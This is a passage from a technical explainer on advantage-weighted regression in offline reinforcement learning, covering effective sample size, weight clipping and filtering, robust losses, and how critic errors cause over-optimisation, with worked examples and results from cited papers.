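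Using raw Q in place of A makes the imbalance much worse. Since exp(βQ) = exp(βV) × exp(βA), each state's weight is multiplied by a further exp(βV), so high-value states dominate. For the LEGO arm, a state 20 steps from success has a value of 5.4, and one 60 steps away has a value of 1.6. With β = 1, the first gets about 46 times the weight of the second, even if every action in both states is average. The network would learn the last few movements well and the approach poorly. This would explain why subtracting V mattered so much in the tests of AWR.

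The same problem arises when the weights apply to whole attempts. *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* (2023) notes that weighting attempts by their returns favours those with lucky starting states, so it first subtracts from each attempt's return the return expected from its starting state.

### How copying produces new actions

The weighted loss contains only recorded actions, but a policy trained on it can still take unrecorded ones. This happens most simply when the policy averages recorded actions.

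Suppose that in one state, half the recorded actions are a = −1 with an advantage of 0, and half are a = +1 with an advantage of 1. (These advantages are measured from the worse action. Subtracting their average of 0.5 would change nothing here.) The weights are 1 and e^β. Fit a single Gaussian to this data. The best mean is the weighted average of the recorded actions,

m = (e^β − 1)/(e^β + 1) = tanh(β/2),

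and the best variance is 1 − m². The last column of the table gives the share of the Gaussian's actions that fall between −0.5 and 0.5, at least half a unit from anything in the log.

| β | Share of weight on +1 | Mean action | Standard deviation | Actions between −0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.46 | 0.89 | 38% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.91 | 0.43 | 17% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.01 | almost none |

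At β = 0, where the policy is supposed to copy the data, its most likely action is 0, which never occurs in the data. If −1 means passing an obstacle on the left and +1 means passing it on the right, then 0 means driving into it. This can happen even if the critic's value for 0 is correctly very low, because the loss uses the critic's values only at −1 and +1.

So a low β keeps the ideal policy π_β close to the data, but not the fitted policy. Raising β helps here because it leaves only one group of actions with much weight. It wouldn't help if both routes were equally good, since the mean would be 0 at every β.

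The order of the arguments in the KL divergence contributes to this. KL(π_β‖π_θ) is very large if the network gives almost no probability to an action that π_β takes, so the Gaussian has to stretch over both groups. Putting probability in the gap between them increases the divergence much less. Minimising KL(π_θ‖π_β) instead would push the Gaussian towards one group, but computing it requires the behaviour policy's probabilities.

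Researchers sometimes choose AWR on the grounds that its actions stay within the convex hull of the recorded ones, which is the set of their weighted averages. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) gives this reason and adds that AWR doesn't have to query the critic on out-of-distribution actions. The second reason is sound, but the first offers little protection here, because the convex hull of −1 and +1 includes everything between them. The convex hull argument also applies only to the Gaussian's mean, not to random samples from it. At β = 3, 41% of the samples are above 1 and therefore outside the hull.

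The policy can also take unrecorded actions when the robot reaches states that aren't in the log, where the network has to generalise. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) took policies trained offline with advantage weights, let them continue learning online, and compared their actions with an expert's. In many tasks, the extra training brought the policy closer to the expert in the states that the policy itself visited, but hardly changed the error in the logged states. This suggests that the offline policies had already learned about as much as they could in the logged states. The weights on recorded actions don't directly control what the policy does in states outside the log, however they are chosen.

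### When more data makes the policy worse

Averaging seems risky when a log combines several kinds of behaviour. In *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024) found a failure of this sort. They collected logs from simulated humanoids that were learning to stand, walk or run, and recalculated all the rewards for the standing task. AWAC learned to stand from any one of the three logs, but scored close to zero when trained on all three together.

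The researchers plotted the ideal weighted distribution for a similar mixed dataset, from a simulated running robot, and found that its mean was far from the fitted Gaussian's. Further tests suggested that this gap had a different cause from the similar one in the two-mode example. They tried several remedies, including more critics, choosing the best of several sampled actions, and drawing records in proportion to their weights. Enlarging the policy network from two layers of 256 units to five layers of 1,024 made the most difference. The table gives AWAC's average score over the humanoid tasks, where 100 is the best return in the data.

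| Data | Policy network | Critic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task only | Small | Small | 70.6 |
| Mixed tasks | Small | Small | 18.2 |
| Mixed tasks | Small | Large | 26.4 |
| Mixed tasks | Large | Small | 88.3 |

(The last two rows also use five critics instead of two, which helped only slightly in other comparisons.)

Cetin and colleagues' explanation is that the small policy network stops adapting too early. The critic keeps changing during training, which changes the weights and the ideal policy, and a small network loses the ability to keep up. As evidence, they found on one task that periodically resetting the small network's parameters improved its final score, while the same resets didn't help the large network.

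The large network still produced a Gaussian, so the Gaussian shape can't be the whole cause of the failure. More flexible distributions made performance collapse in the researchers' tests. But a larger network might also average less. If the walking and standing records come from states that it can tell apart and the small network can't, it doesn't need to average them. The experiment doesn't separate this explanation from the researchers'.

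### Choosing between modes with a latent variable

A mixture of Gaussians can place one on each group of actions and leave the gap empty. Chen, Ghadirzadeh and colleagues (2022) tested this in *LAPO* on a task much like the obstacle example. Going left gives a reward of 1, going right gives 10, and anything in between hits the obstacle and gives 0. The log contains more left turns than right ones. AWAC averaged 2.43 with a single Gaussian and 4.39 with a mixture.

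If the mixture never hit the obstacle, an average of 4.39 means it went right only 38% of the time. It no longer averaged the actions, but it still gave most of its probability to the common, worse one, as π_β itself does when β is too small. On the paper's larger benchmarks, the mixture was often no better than the single Gaussian.

LAPO (latent-variable advantage-weighted policy optimization) adds a hidden number or list of numbers, z, that stands for which kind of action to take. A network called the *decoder* turns a state and a value of z into an action. Training repeats these steps:

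1. Fit the decoder to the recorded actions, with weights exp(βA), so that typical values of z produce mostly high-advantage actions.
2. Update the critic, using actions from the current combination of latent policy and decoder.
3. Recalculate the advantages and weights.
4. Train the *latent policy*, a second network that chooses z, to maximise the critic's value for the decoded action.

A Gaussian over z is safer than one over actions, because values near a good z usually decode to similar actions rather than to a blend of left and right. On the obstacle task, the decoder with randomly drawn z averaged 4.24, about the same as the mixture. Adding the latent policy raised the average to 10.00, which means the agent always went to the right. The weights therefore explain only part of LAPO's success, and the rest came from using the critic to choose among the actions the decoder can produce.

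Chen and colleagues tested LAPO on 12 simulated tasks with mixed data, and it did best on nine. It scored 86 on a medium-sized maze, compared with 0.3 for AWAC. The latent policy made a large difference on the maze tasks, where the logs contained few good attempts, but it made little difference on the walking tasks they checked.

LAPO can still produce unrecorded actions. The latent policy must keep z within a fixed range, and performance fell sharply when the researchers removed the limit, apparently because the decoder gives data-like actions only for values of z like those in its training. Even within the range, a continuous decoder that can produce both −1 and +1 has to pass through the values between them somewhere. Training can only make that stretch of z narrow. (Diffusion policies are another way to represent several separate groups of actions.)

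### Regression towards improved actions

Averaging lets in unrecorded actions by accident, but a learner may want some on purpose, for instance if the log holds no really good action for a state. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, change what the policy imitates. An auxiliary network proposes a small change δ to each recorded action, trained to raise the critic's value while paying a penalty for the size of the change. The policy then minimises

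exp(β[Q(s, a+δ) − V(s)]) × ‖a + δ − π(s)‖²,

where the last factor is the squared distance from the policy's action to the improved one.

The allowed distance shrinks as the recorded action's advantage grows, in proportion to exp(−αA), where α sets the rate. The policy can therefore move far from poor actions but must stay close to good ones. The researchers reason that expert actions cluster in a narrow range, so they need a tight limit to keep the critic's extrapolation errors small, while poor actions are more scattered and a looser limit leaves room for improvement.

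Their method, ANQ, scored a total of 442 on six maze tasks, compared with 132 for AWAC and 392 for implicit Q-learning, which also fits its policy with advantage weights. ANQ trains its critic differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the improved actions. Varying the penalty tests that effect more directly. A very high penalty keeps actions almost exactly as recorded. As the researchers lowered it, performance first rose and then fell, and in some runs the critic's values grew without limit. Small departures from the data improved performance, but they removed the protection that comes from never using the critic to evaluate unrecorded actions.

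The policy still minimises a squared error, so the averaging problem remains. If the improved actions in the two-mode example were −0.9 and 1.1, the policy would output a weighted average of the two.

### Why positive weights can lead back to plain imitation

The exponential is always positive, so even the worst recorded action gets some weight, and the loss falls when the network makes that action more likely. This does no harm in the brick example, because presses and slides occur in the same state and their probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other.

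With continuous states, however, almost every state in the log occurs only once. Suppose one state has a single recorded action with an advantage of −2, and another has one with an advantage of +2. At β = 1, the weights are 0.14 and 7.4. If the network can fit each state separately, the best fit in the first state is to copy the bad action, because no other action was recorded there. The small weight reduces the penalty for not copying it but doesn't change where the minimum of the loss is. Park and colleagues point out that a highly expressive network with limited data could memorise every recorded action this way and revert to unweighted cloning.

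In that extreme, β affects the order in which the network learns the actions but not the final policy. The weights are effective because the network tends to treat similar states alike, so a good action in one state competes with a bad action in a similar state. Anything that encourages this tendency, such as stopping training early or using a smaller network, should make the weights more effective.

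This is compatible with Cetin and colleagues' finding that larger networks were better, because the flaw depends on how expressive the network is relative to the data, and their logs held hundreds of thousands of records or more. They also found that simple Gaussians had a useful regularising effect, which would fit the memorisation argument, although they didn't test it.

One alternative is to give no weight to actions that are no better than average. *Stochastic MeanFlow Policies* (2026) fits a generative policy this way, with weights that are zero at the baseline and rise with the advantage. If a state's only recorded action is bad, that state then contributes nothing to the fit, and the network's output there depends on what it learned from similar states. However, π_β is no longer the target of the fit, and an error in the critic can remove a good action from the data. A zero weight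 also does not directly lower the probability of a bad action, so the network may still choose that action if the data from similar states makes it likely.

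## How a high inverse temperature leaves few samples to learn from

Giving a record zero weight removes it from the training data. A high β does almost the same to most of a log, because ordinary records end up with so little weight next to the best ones that they hardly affect the fit. The *effective sample size* (ESS) measures how much is left. It is the number of equally weighted records that would carry as much information as the weighted ones:

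ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²,

where the sums run over all the records. If all n weights are equal, the ESS is n, and if one weight dwarfs the rest, it is close to 1. For the 100 records of the misplaced brick, with 80 presses and 20 slides, the ESS is 100 at β = 0, 44 at β = 0.5 and 23 at β = 1. As β grows further it approaches 20, the number of slides.

The formula for effective sample size (ESS) comes from the variance of an average. If n independent measurements x each have variance s², their plain average has variance s²/n, while the weighted average Σwx/Σw has variance s²Σw²/(Σw)². Setting the weighted average's variance equal to s²/ESS gives ESS = (Σw)²/Σw².

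This assumes that the weights are independent of the measurements, which isn't true when both depend on the same recorded action. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives the formula for that case too, but only as an approximation. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, argue that the derivation needs so many assumptions that the result is hard to defend even as a reasonable approximation. Consecutive steps of a robot's attempt also resemble each other, so a log holds less independent information than its length suggests. It seems best to treat the ESS as a rough gauge of how unequal the weights are.

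### The fraction that survives

Suppose the advantages in a log follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The average weight is then exp(β²σ²/2), as before. Since w² = exp(2βA), putting 2β in place of β gives an average squared weight of exp(2β²σ²). In a large log, the surviving fraction is therefore

ESS/n = (average of w)² / (average of w²) = exp(β²σ²) / exp(2β²σ²) = exp(−β²σ²).

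At β = 3, the effective sample size (ESS) is about 10% of the log if σ = 0.5, but only about 0.01% if σ = 1. For a log the size of the LEGO arm's, with 30,000 records, that is about 3,200 and 4 records, respectively. The ESS grows only in proportion to the size of the log, so an ESS of 1,000 with σ = 1 would take about 8 million records.

For the same normal distribution, the expected gain in value from reweighting is βσ², which grows only in proportion to β. A gain of one standard deviation leaves 37% of the data, two leaves 1.8%, and three leaves 0.01%. The KL divergence is β²σ²/2, so the fraction of data left is also exp(−2 × KL), and each extra unit of divergence reduces it to about 14% of its previous value.

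We can also solve the formula for the β that keeps a given fraction. Keeping 10% requires βσ to be about 1.5. *Extrapolation of Tempered Posteriors* (2025) applies the same idea in Bayesian statistics, raising a similar parameter in steps whose size is limited by a minimum ESS.

An inverse temperature β that suits one task can fail on another with larger advantages. *AWLS* (2026), a paper on training robot manipulation policies, notes that the weights can then exceed the largest number the computer can store, or the effective sample size (ESS) of a batch can fall towards 1.

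When a method leaves out Z(s), the few samples that still have significant weight also come mostly from the states with the widest spread of advantages, so the policy has very little data to learn from in other states.

### Noisy gradients and overfitting

A network trains on small random batches of records from the log. The gradient for a batch, which sets how the parameters change, is a weighted sum of the gradients for its records, so a low effective sample size (ESS) makes it noisy. With β = 3 and σ = 0.5, a batch of 256 records has an ESS of about 27.

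With σ = 1, most of the weight should come from actions about three standard deviations above average. Only one record in 740 is that good, so 71% of batches contain none. These batches move the network towards moderately good actions, and then an occasional batch with one very large weight moves it elsewhere. *Reinforced sequential Monte Carlo for amortised sampling* (2025) describes this problem in a related setting, where a network learns to draw samples from a complicated distribution. When only a few samples have non-negligible weights, the gradient estimates vary more and training becomes unstable.

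Training for longer averages out the noise between batches, but the network still converges to fit the few records that have most of the weight. It can memorise them, including any luck that made them look good. Park and colleagues observed this kind of overfitting in AWR. Sampling records in proportion to their weights, as *Learning to Fold* does, makes better use of each batch but adds no information to the log. If four records have nearly all the weight, the batches will consist mostly of copies of those four.

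### Four value learners, 64 settings each

How much does this matter in practice? Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rates*, measured the ESS over a wide range of settings. They studied policies that receive a goal along with the state. Their logs contain no rewards, so they pick a state from later in the same attempt and treat it as the goal the robot was heading for. They compared four ways of learning values, which produce different kinds of advantage:

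- GCIQL uses Q − V, the advantage as defined earlier.
- GCIVL uses the rise in V from one state to the next.
- QRL learns a distance to the goal and uses the reduction in that distance.
- CRL learns how reachable the goal is after an action, and subtracts a baseline for the state.

All four then fit a policy with AWR, capping the weights at 100. The tasks were moving a four-legged robot through a medium and a large maze (AntMaze-M and AntMaze-L), moving a cube with a robot arm (Cube), and handling several objects with an arm (Scene).

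The researchers tried the same 64 combinations of learning rate and β for each learner and task, with five random seeds per combination. The learning rate ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻² and β from 0 to 30. (They write α for β and call it the temperature.) They split training into four phases. In each phase after the first, they started every combination from the best policy of the previous phase.

In the table, a setting is "near the best" if its success rate is at least 90% of the highest rate the same learner reached on the same task. The last two columns are averages over all settings. If every record had equal weight, the ESS would be 100% and the top 5% of records would hold 5% of the weight.

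| Task | Learner | Best success rate | Settings near the best | ESS | Weight on top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze-M | CRL | 83% | 66% | 33% | 25% |
| | QRL | 84% | 59% | 54% | 11% |
| | GCIQL | 70% | 3% | 14% | 49% |
| | GCIVL | 74% | 3% | 47% | 15% |
| AntMaze-L | CRL | 54% | 17% | 33% | 22% |
| | QRL | 55% | 23% | 60% | 10% |
| | GCIQL | 24% | 14% | 14% | 52% |
| | GCIVL | 17% | 2% | 46% | 15% |
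| Cube | CRL | 28% | 8% | 43% | 19% |
| | QRL | 18% | 2% | 47% | 15% |
| | GCIQL | 77% | 28% | 16% | 48% |
| | GCIVL | 91% | 56% | 56% | 13% |
| Scene | CRL | 19% | 3% | 45% | 18% |
| | QRL | 22% | 8% | 47% | 15% |
| | GCIQL | 87% | 47% | 13% | 56% |
| | GCIVL | 73% | 41% | 52% | 14% |

GCIQL had by far the most concentrated weights on every task. At its ESS of 14% on AntMaze-M, a training batch of 1,024 records is equivalent to about 143 equally weighted records. GCIQL was also hard to tune there, as only 3% of its settings were near the best. But GCIVL was equally hard to tune with an ESS of 47%, so concentrated weights can't fully explain the difficulty. On Scene, GCIQL had the lowest ESS in the table but also the highest success rate of the four learners.

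Töpperwien and colleagues also measured the correlation between ESS and return across each learner's 320 runs on AntMaze-M. It was −0.86 for CRL, so runs with more concentrated weights tended to earn higher returns, and between 0.02 and 0.10 for the other three learners. When they used success rate instead of return and controlled for the learning rate, the correlation was still −0.81 for CRL but rose to 0.45 for GCIQL, meaning that GCIQL runs with less concentrated weights tended to succeed more often.

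The researchers suggest that concentration helps only if the records with the most weight are good examples to copy. That seems plausible, although they stress that the correlations don't establish a cause. CRL's result could also arise because a critic that has learned little gives every action about the same advantage, which produces both a high ESS and a poor policy. Controlling for the learning rate should remove some of this effect, but perhaps not all of it, because the control assumes a linear relationship, while very low and very high rates can both be bad.

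The 3% figures are also rather fragile, since 3% of 64 settings is just two. When the researchers trained GCIQL's critic on three recorded rewards at a time instead of one, the share of settings near the best on AntMaze-M rose from 3% to 20%, and the best success rate rose from 70% to 79%. So part of GCIQL's difficulty came from how it learned values, before any weighting. The restarts affected the figures too. With three seeds, QRL's share was 36% with restarts and 14% with uninterrupted training, while GCIQL's was 5% and 2%.

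Across the tasks, the learning rate alone usually explained more than half of the variation in success, while β never explained more than 7%. β may still matter, because the learning rate varied by a factor of 10,000 and the statistical model could miss an effect that rises and then falls as β increases.

The researchers also tested the normal-distribution formula on three of the tasks. They rescaled the advantages to a standard deviation of 1 and recomputed the weights with β = 1, for which the formula predicts an ESS of 37%. The twelve resulting ESS values ranged from 9% to 36%. Real advantages probably include more extreme high values than a normal distribution does, which would make the formula overestimate the ESS.

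### Limiting the largest weights

The simplest remedy is to clip the weights by capping exp(βA) at a maximum. The table shows the effects of clipping and some other changes when the advantages are normally distributed with σ = 1. The middle column is the weighted average advantage of the recorded actions.

| Weight | Average advantage | ESS |
|---|---|---|
| exp(A) | 1.00 | 37% |
| exp(3A) | 3.00 | 0.01% |
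| exp(3A), at most 20 | 1.17 | 33% |
| 1 if A > 0, otherwise 0 | 0.80 | 50% |
| 1 + 3A, or 0 if that is negative | 1.07 | 42% |

Clipping the weights at 20 raises the ESS at β = 3 from almost nothing to a third of the log. But it gives the same weight to every action with an advantage above 1, which is 16% of them, so training no longer favors outstanding actions over good ones within that group. The average advantage falls from 3.00 to 1.17, not much more than β = 1 gives without clipping. Raising β from 1 to 3 with this limit in place therefore produces only a small part of the change that the formula for π_β implies.

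Töpperwien and colleagues recomputed their weights with different limits, without retraining the policies. For GCIQL on AntMaze-M, lowering the limit from 200 to 20 raised the ESS from 12% to 18% and reduced the share of weight on the top 5% of records from 53% to 36%. GCIQL still had the most concentrated weights on every task.

Researchers also often clip weights when they estimate a new policy's performance by dividing each recorded outcome by the probability of the action taken, because rare actions get huge weights that make the estimate noisy. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization*, give an example in which this noise leads a learner to pick the worse of two policies 36.5% of the time. They accept a small bias to reduce the noise, and derive a formula for the clipping threshold that minimises the expected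 squared error. But with exponential weights and a high β, the bias from clipping isn't necessarily small, as the fall from 3.00 to 1.17 shows.

Another option is to limit the advantages before taking the exponential. *AWLS* rescales them to run from 0 to 1, so the largest weight is at most R = e^β times the smallest, and proves that the ESS is at least 4R/(1 + R)² of the batch. The ESS is therefore at least 79% of the batch at β = 1 and 18% at β = 3. *Learning to Fold* clips its advantages to between −2 and 2, which makes R = e⁴, or about 55, so the same bound guarantees 7%.

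Rescaling also has drawbacks. One extreme advantage can squeeze all the others together, and if the actions are about equally good, stretching tiny differences to fill the range from 0 to 1 mostly amplifies the critic's errors. The most extreme form of rescaling would use only the rank of each advantage. Töpperwien and colleagues found that this gives an ESS of 92% for every learner, because evenly spaced ranks produce the same weights regardless of how large the critic estimates the differences to be.

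### Keeping or discarding each action

A binary filter gives a weight of 1 to actions with a positive estimated advantage and 0 to the rest. No kept record outweighs another, so the ESS equals the number of records kept. However, the policy imitates all the kept actions equally, and the filter has no β to adjust.

Wang, Novikov and colleagues compared this filter with exponential weights in *Critic Regularized Regression* (CRR). Their exponential version uses a temperature of 1, so β = 1, and caps the weights at 20. They also tested a stricter filter, which keeps an action only if the critic rates it above the best of four actions sampled from the current policy, instead of above their average. The table gives some of their scores on simulated tasks.

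| Task | Cloning | Exponential | Binary | Strict binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 386 | 664 | 860 | 858 |
| Walker Stand | 386 | 797 | 881 | 929 |
| Cheetah Run | 407 | 577 | 453 | 415 |
| Manipulator Insert Ball | 385 | 625 | 654 | 636 |
| Humanoid Run | 382 | 586 | 412 | 226 |
| Humanoid Corridor | 220 | 918 | 484 | 245 |
| Rodent Two Tap | 325 | 543 | 615 | 588 |

The binary filters did better than the exponential on most of the easy tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a cart, but the exponential did much better on the humanoid tasks. The researchers suggest that a few good records are enough for easy tasks, so removing poor actions completely helps, whereas the exponential still copies some of them. On hard tasks, the filters may leave too little to learn from. On Humanoid Run, the ordinary filter kept 10–12% of the actions, while the strict one kept 2–5% and scored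 lower.

This fits the idea that a small ESS hurts most when the task is hard to learn, with some exceptions. The exponential does better on Cheetah Run, which is in the easy group, and the filters do better on Rodent Two Tap, where a simulated rat has to time its movements. The exponential may also do worse on easy tasks because β = 1 was too low. The researchers tried temperatures from 0.1 to 3 on a few tasks and saw little effect, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

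The scores also reflect how actions and saved policies were selected, not just the weights. At test time, every version of CRR sampled several actions from the policy and used the critic to choose among them. The researchers also reported the best saved version of each policy, which they found by running all of them in the simulator, something a person with only logged data couldn't do.

How many recorded actions pass the filter also depends on the critic. With the strict filter, Wang, Novikov and colleagues found that more actions passed as the policy improved, although fewer should beat a better policy. They suspect that the critic increasingly overrated the recorded actions.

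*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) reports that on three robotics tasks, a comparison method with a hard threshold kept only 19 to 27 of every 100 steps that the robot had recorded by itself. VLAs are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements.

### Weights that fall to zero

The q-exponential lies between the exponential and a hard filter. For q < 1 it is

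exp_q(x) = [1 + (1 − q)x]^(1/(1−q)),

with the value 0 wherever the bracket is negative. As q approaches 1, it becomes the ordinary exponential. Zhu, Wang and Nagai (2025), in *Fat-to-Thin Policy Optimization*, use q = 0, which makes the weight 1 + βA, or zero for any action with an advantage below −1/β.

For the misplaced brick, pressing has an advantage of −0.8, so its weight reaches zero at β = 1.25 and the ideal policy always slides. With ordinary exponential weights, the policy would still press 2.6% of the time at that β. At low β, the q-exponential favors sliding less strongly than the exponential does. At β = 0.5, its policy slides 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the exponential.

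The q = 0 weights have a justification similar to the exponential's, with the ESS in place of the KL divergence. By the same Lagrangian method, the weights with the highest average advantage at a given ESS are proportional to A plus a constant, with negative values set to zero, and the q = 0 weights have this form. In the table of weight functions, 1 + 3A has an average advantage of 1.07 and an ESS of 42% of the data. A plain exponential with the same average advantage would have an ESS of 32%.

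It can't favour the very best actions as strongly as exponential weighting can, because its weights grow only linearly with the advantage, however large β is. With normally distributed advantages, its weighted average advantage can't exceed 1.25σ, whereas the average under exponential weighting has no upper limit as β increases.

The fitted policy may still give positive probability to actions whose weight is zero. *q-exponential family for policy optimization* (2024) points out that an earlier method fitted a Gaussian to these weights, and a Gaussian gives every action a positive probability. A *sparse* policy can assign zero probability, but if it does so for a recorded action, ln π is minus infinity and the weighted loss breaks down.

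Zhu and colleagues therefore train two policies. A "fat" one, with heavier tails than a Gaussian, learns from the weighted data. A "thin" sparse one then learns to match it using its own sampled actions, so it never has to evaluate a recorded action outside its range. The thin policy, which is the one that acts, scored highest on a simulated medical treatment task and did well against other offline methods on simulated robots. The methods compared differ in policy shape and training as well as in weights, so these results can't show how much the zero weights contribute.

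### Robust losses and prioritised sampling

The influence of a poor action also depends on the loss function. With a squared error, a record's influence on the policy is its weight times the distance between its action and the policy's current action, so a poor action with a small weight can still matter if it is far away. *CAWR* (Hu, 2025) derives an upper bound on the resulting error. This bound grows with the share of poor actions in the log and with their distance from the good ones.

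Hu replaces the squared error with losses under which distant actions pull less strongly on the fit. With the absolute error (L1), an action's pull does not depend on its distance, and the best fit is the weighted median instead of the weighted mean. In the earlier example with half the actions at −1 and the better half at +1, the weighted median is +1 at every positive β, while the weighted mean falls in the gap between −1 and +1.

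Good actions can also have no effect on the median. If only 10% of the records are at +1, the median stays at −1 until β exceeds 2.2, the point at which the good actions hold half the weight. With another loss, called Flat, an action's pull fades to zero with distance, so actions far from the current policy have no effect, whether good or bad. Hu starts with a wide range in which actions still count and narrows it during training.

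CAWR also draws records for training the policy with a probability that rises with their advantage, then applies the usual weights without correcting for the uneven sampling. The probabilities and the weights follow the same exponential, so apart from a cap on the weights, this squares the weights, which is equivalent to doubling β. If the advantages are normally distributed, an ESS of 50% would fall to about 6%.

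Hu tested the losses on a log from a partly trained one-legged robot, using a fixed critic and a scale on which 100 is close to expert performance. Without the uneven sampling, the squared error scored 59, L1 61 and Flat 76. The sampling made a larger difference on some other logs. For a simulated running robot with half its data from an expert, uneven sampling raised the squared error's score from 63 to 93, while switching to L1 without it gave 59. Simply increasing β might have produced much of the same gain.

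The changes don't always combine well. With Flat, some ways of setting the sampling probabilities lowered the one-legged robot's score from 76 to between 30 and 52. On the running robot's purely expert data, L1 with uneven sampling scored 91, slightly below the ordinary method's 94. When nearly every recorded action is good, concentrating on some of the records mainly reduces the amount of data. Hu's scores are the highest that each policy reached at any point in training, which favours methods whose performance fluctuates, as it tends to when a few records have most of the weight.

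## How critic errors become bad actions

When a few records have most of the weight, the policy depends heavily on the accuracy of the critic's estimates for them. The exponent contains these estimates rather than true values, so an overrated action gains probability just as a good one does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in some state the LEGO arm can press, slide or twist the brick. The behaviour policy presses with probability 0.70, slides with probability 0.29 and twists with probability 0.01. The true values are 1 for pressing, 2 for sliding and 0 for twisting, which knocks the brick off. The critic's estimates are correct for pressing and sliding, but it was trained on very few twists and estimates their value at 3. The returns in the table come from following π_β for one step and the behaviour policy afterwards.

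| β | Press | Slide | Twist | Estimated return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 29% | 1% | 1.31 | 1.28 |
| 1.5 | 31.8% | 59.1% | 9.1% | 1.77 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 6.6% | 55.2% | 38.2% | 2.32 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 16.3% | 83.4% | 2.83 | 0.33 |

At low β, most of the probability that leaves pressing goes to sliding, which improves the true return until it peaks at about β = 1.6. Above that, twisting gains probability, mostly from sliding, and becomes the most likely action once β passes ln 29 (about 3.4). With a correct critic, the return at β = 5 would be 1.98.

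This is *over-optimisation*, which means raising a policy's estimated value past the point where its true return starts to fall. We can't detect it from the estimated return, because that always rises with β when the estimates are fixed. Keeping the policy within the support of the data doesn't prevent it, because twisting is in the data.

### When a larger β lowers the true return

Write the estimate as Q̂ = Q + e, where e is the critic's error. The calculation that gave Var(Q) as the slope of the return now gives

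dE[Q]/dβ = Cov(Q, Q̂) = Var(Q) + Cov(Q, e),

with the variance and covariances taken under π_β. The true return therefore falls only if the critic tends to overrate the worse actions, and does so strongly enough to outweigh the real differences between actions. In the example, the two terms are 0.22 and −0.04 at β = 0, but 0.90 and −1.34 at β = 3. The critic's error is the same at both settings. It hardly matters until twisting has a substantial probability.

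Many errors are harmless by this test. Overrating every action in a state by 5 leaves the action probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels when the weights are normalized. Doubling every value has the same effect as doubling β.

Independent errors are also fairly harmless. Suppose that, over actions drawn from μ, the true values Q are normal with variance σ², and the errors e are independent of them and normal with mean 0 and variance σ_e². The weight exp(βQ̂) is the product exp(βQ) × exp(βe), so it shifts the two distributions separately. The true return still rises by βσ², but the average error rises by βσ_e², so the policy's estimated return is too high by that amount. The errors also raise the KL divergence from β²σ²/2 to β²(σ² + σ_e²)/2 without adding to the true return. If σ_e = σ, the gain in true return at a given divergence is about 71% of what it would be with a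 correct critic.

So a fall requires something worse than ordinary noise. It could come from a large error on a rare, bad action, as in the twisting example, or from an error distribution with very heavy tails.

### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes heavy-tailed reward errors in language models trained to score well on a learned reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. (The paper uses β for the size of the penalty, which is 1/β here.) It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every decaying exponential. If the error e is heavy-tailed, the average of exp(βe) is infinite for any β above 0, so Z(s) is infinite and the formula for π_β no longer defines a policy.

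If the estimated return is heavy-tailed under the original policy, there is provably a policy that reaches any chosen estimated return with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. The construction raises the total probability of outcomes above a threshold t to c/t. Each of those outcomes is worth more than t, so the average rises by roughly c or more, while the divergence tends to zero as t grows. For example, suppose the estimate exceeds x with probability 1/x², for x above 1. Raising the probability of estimates above 1,000 from one in a million to 1% lifts the average by about 20, at a divergence of only 0.08. If the true values have light tails, such a small divergence can hardly change the true return, and nearly all of the gain in estimated return is error.

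Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors and true values are both light-tailed and independent, and the true values have no upper limit, then the true return grows without bound as the penalty shrinks. This can fail without independence. In their example, true values are normally distributed and errors average zero at every true value, but the critic is noisy only for actions with true values between −1 and 1. Selecting for ever higher estimates then picks mostly actions in this range whose errors are large and positive, so the true value stops growing. They put its limit at 0, while a direct calculation gives 1, the top of the noisy range.

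Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two reward models, and the distributions looked mostly light-tailed. Because other researchers had already found over-optimisation with reward models, they suspect that the models' errors depend on the true values. The same seems likely for a critic trained on logged data, because its errors depend on how often the behaviour policy chose an action, and good policies rarely choose bad actions.

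In a finite log, one large critic error can do damage similar to that of infinite tails, because independence protects the policy only when there are enough overrated actions to choose from. If a log has 1,000 records whose true advantages have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the critic overrates one average record by 10, that record gets about 93% of the weight at β = 1. The weighted average of the true advantages then drops from 1 to 0.07. With a million records and a thousand such errors, the average would return to about 1, because the exponential would give more weight to the better actions among the thousand overrated ones.

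### Penalising lost coverage instead of KL divergence

KL divergence is a poor guide to how much an error grows. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error under a new policy π satisfies

E_π[|e|] = E_μ[(π/μ)|e|] ≤ √C × √E_μ[e²], where C = E_μ[(π/μ)²].

The critic's average error under the policy is at most √C times its root-mean-square error on the data. The *coverage coefficient* C is the number of logged samples divided by the effective sample size when the weights are π/μ. In the twisting example, the root-mean-square error is 0.3. At β = 5, C is 70, so the bound is 2.5, which matches the actual average error. The KL divergence is only 3.6, and it can never exceed 4.6 for an action that makes up 1% of the data.

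Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, therefore penalise the chi-squared divergence, which is (C − 1)/2. (Their β is also the penalty.) With this penalty alone, the best policy is

π(a|s) = μ(a|s) × max(0, 1 + β(Q̂(s,a) − c)),

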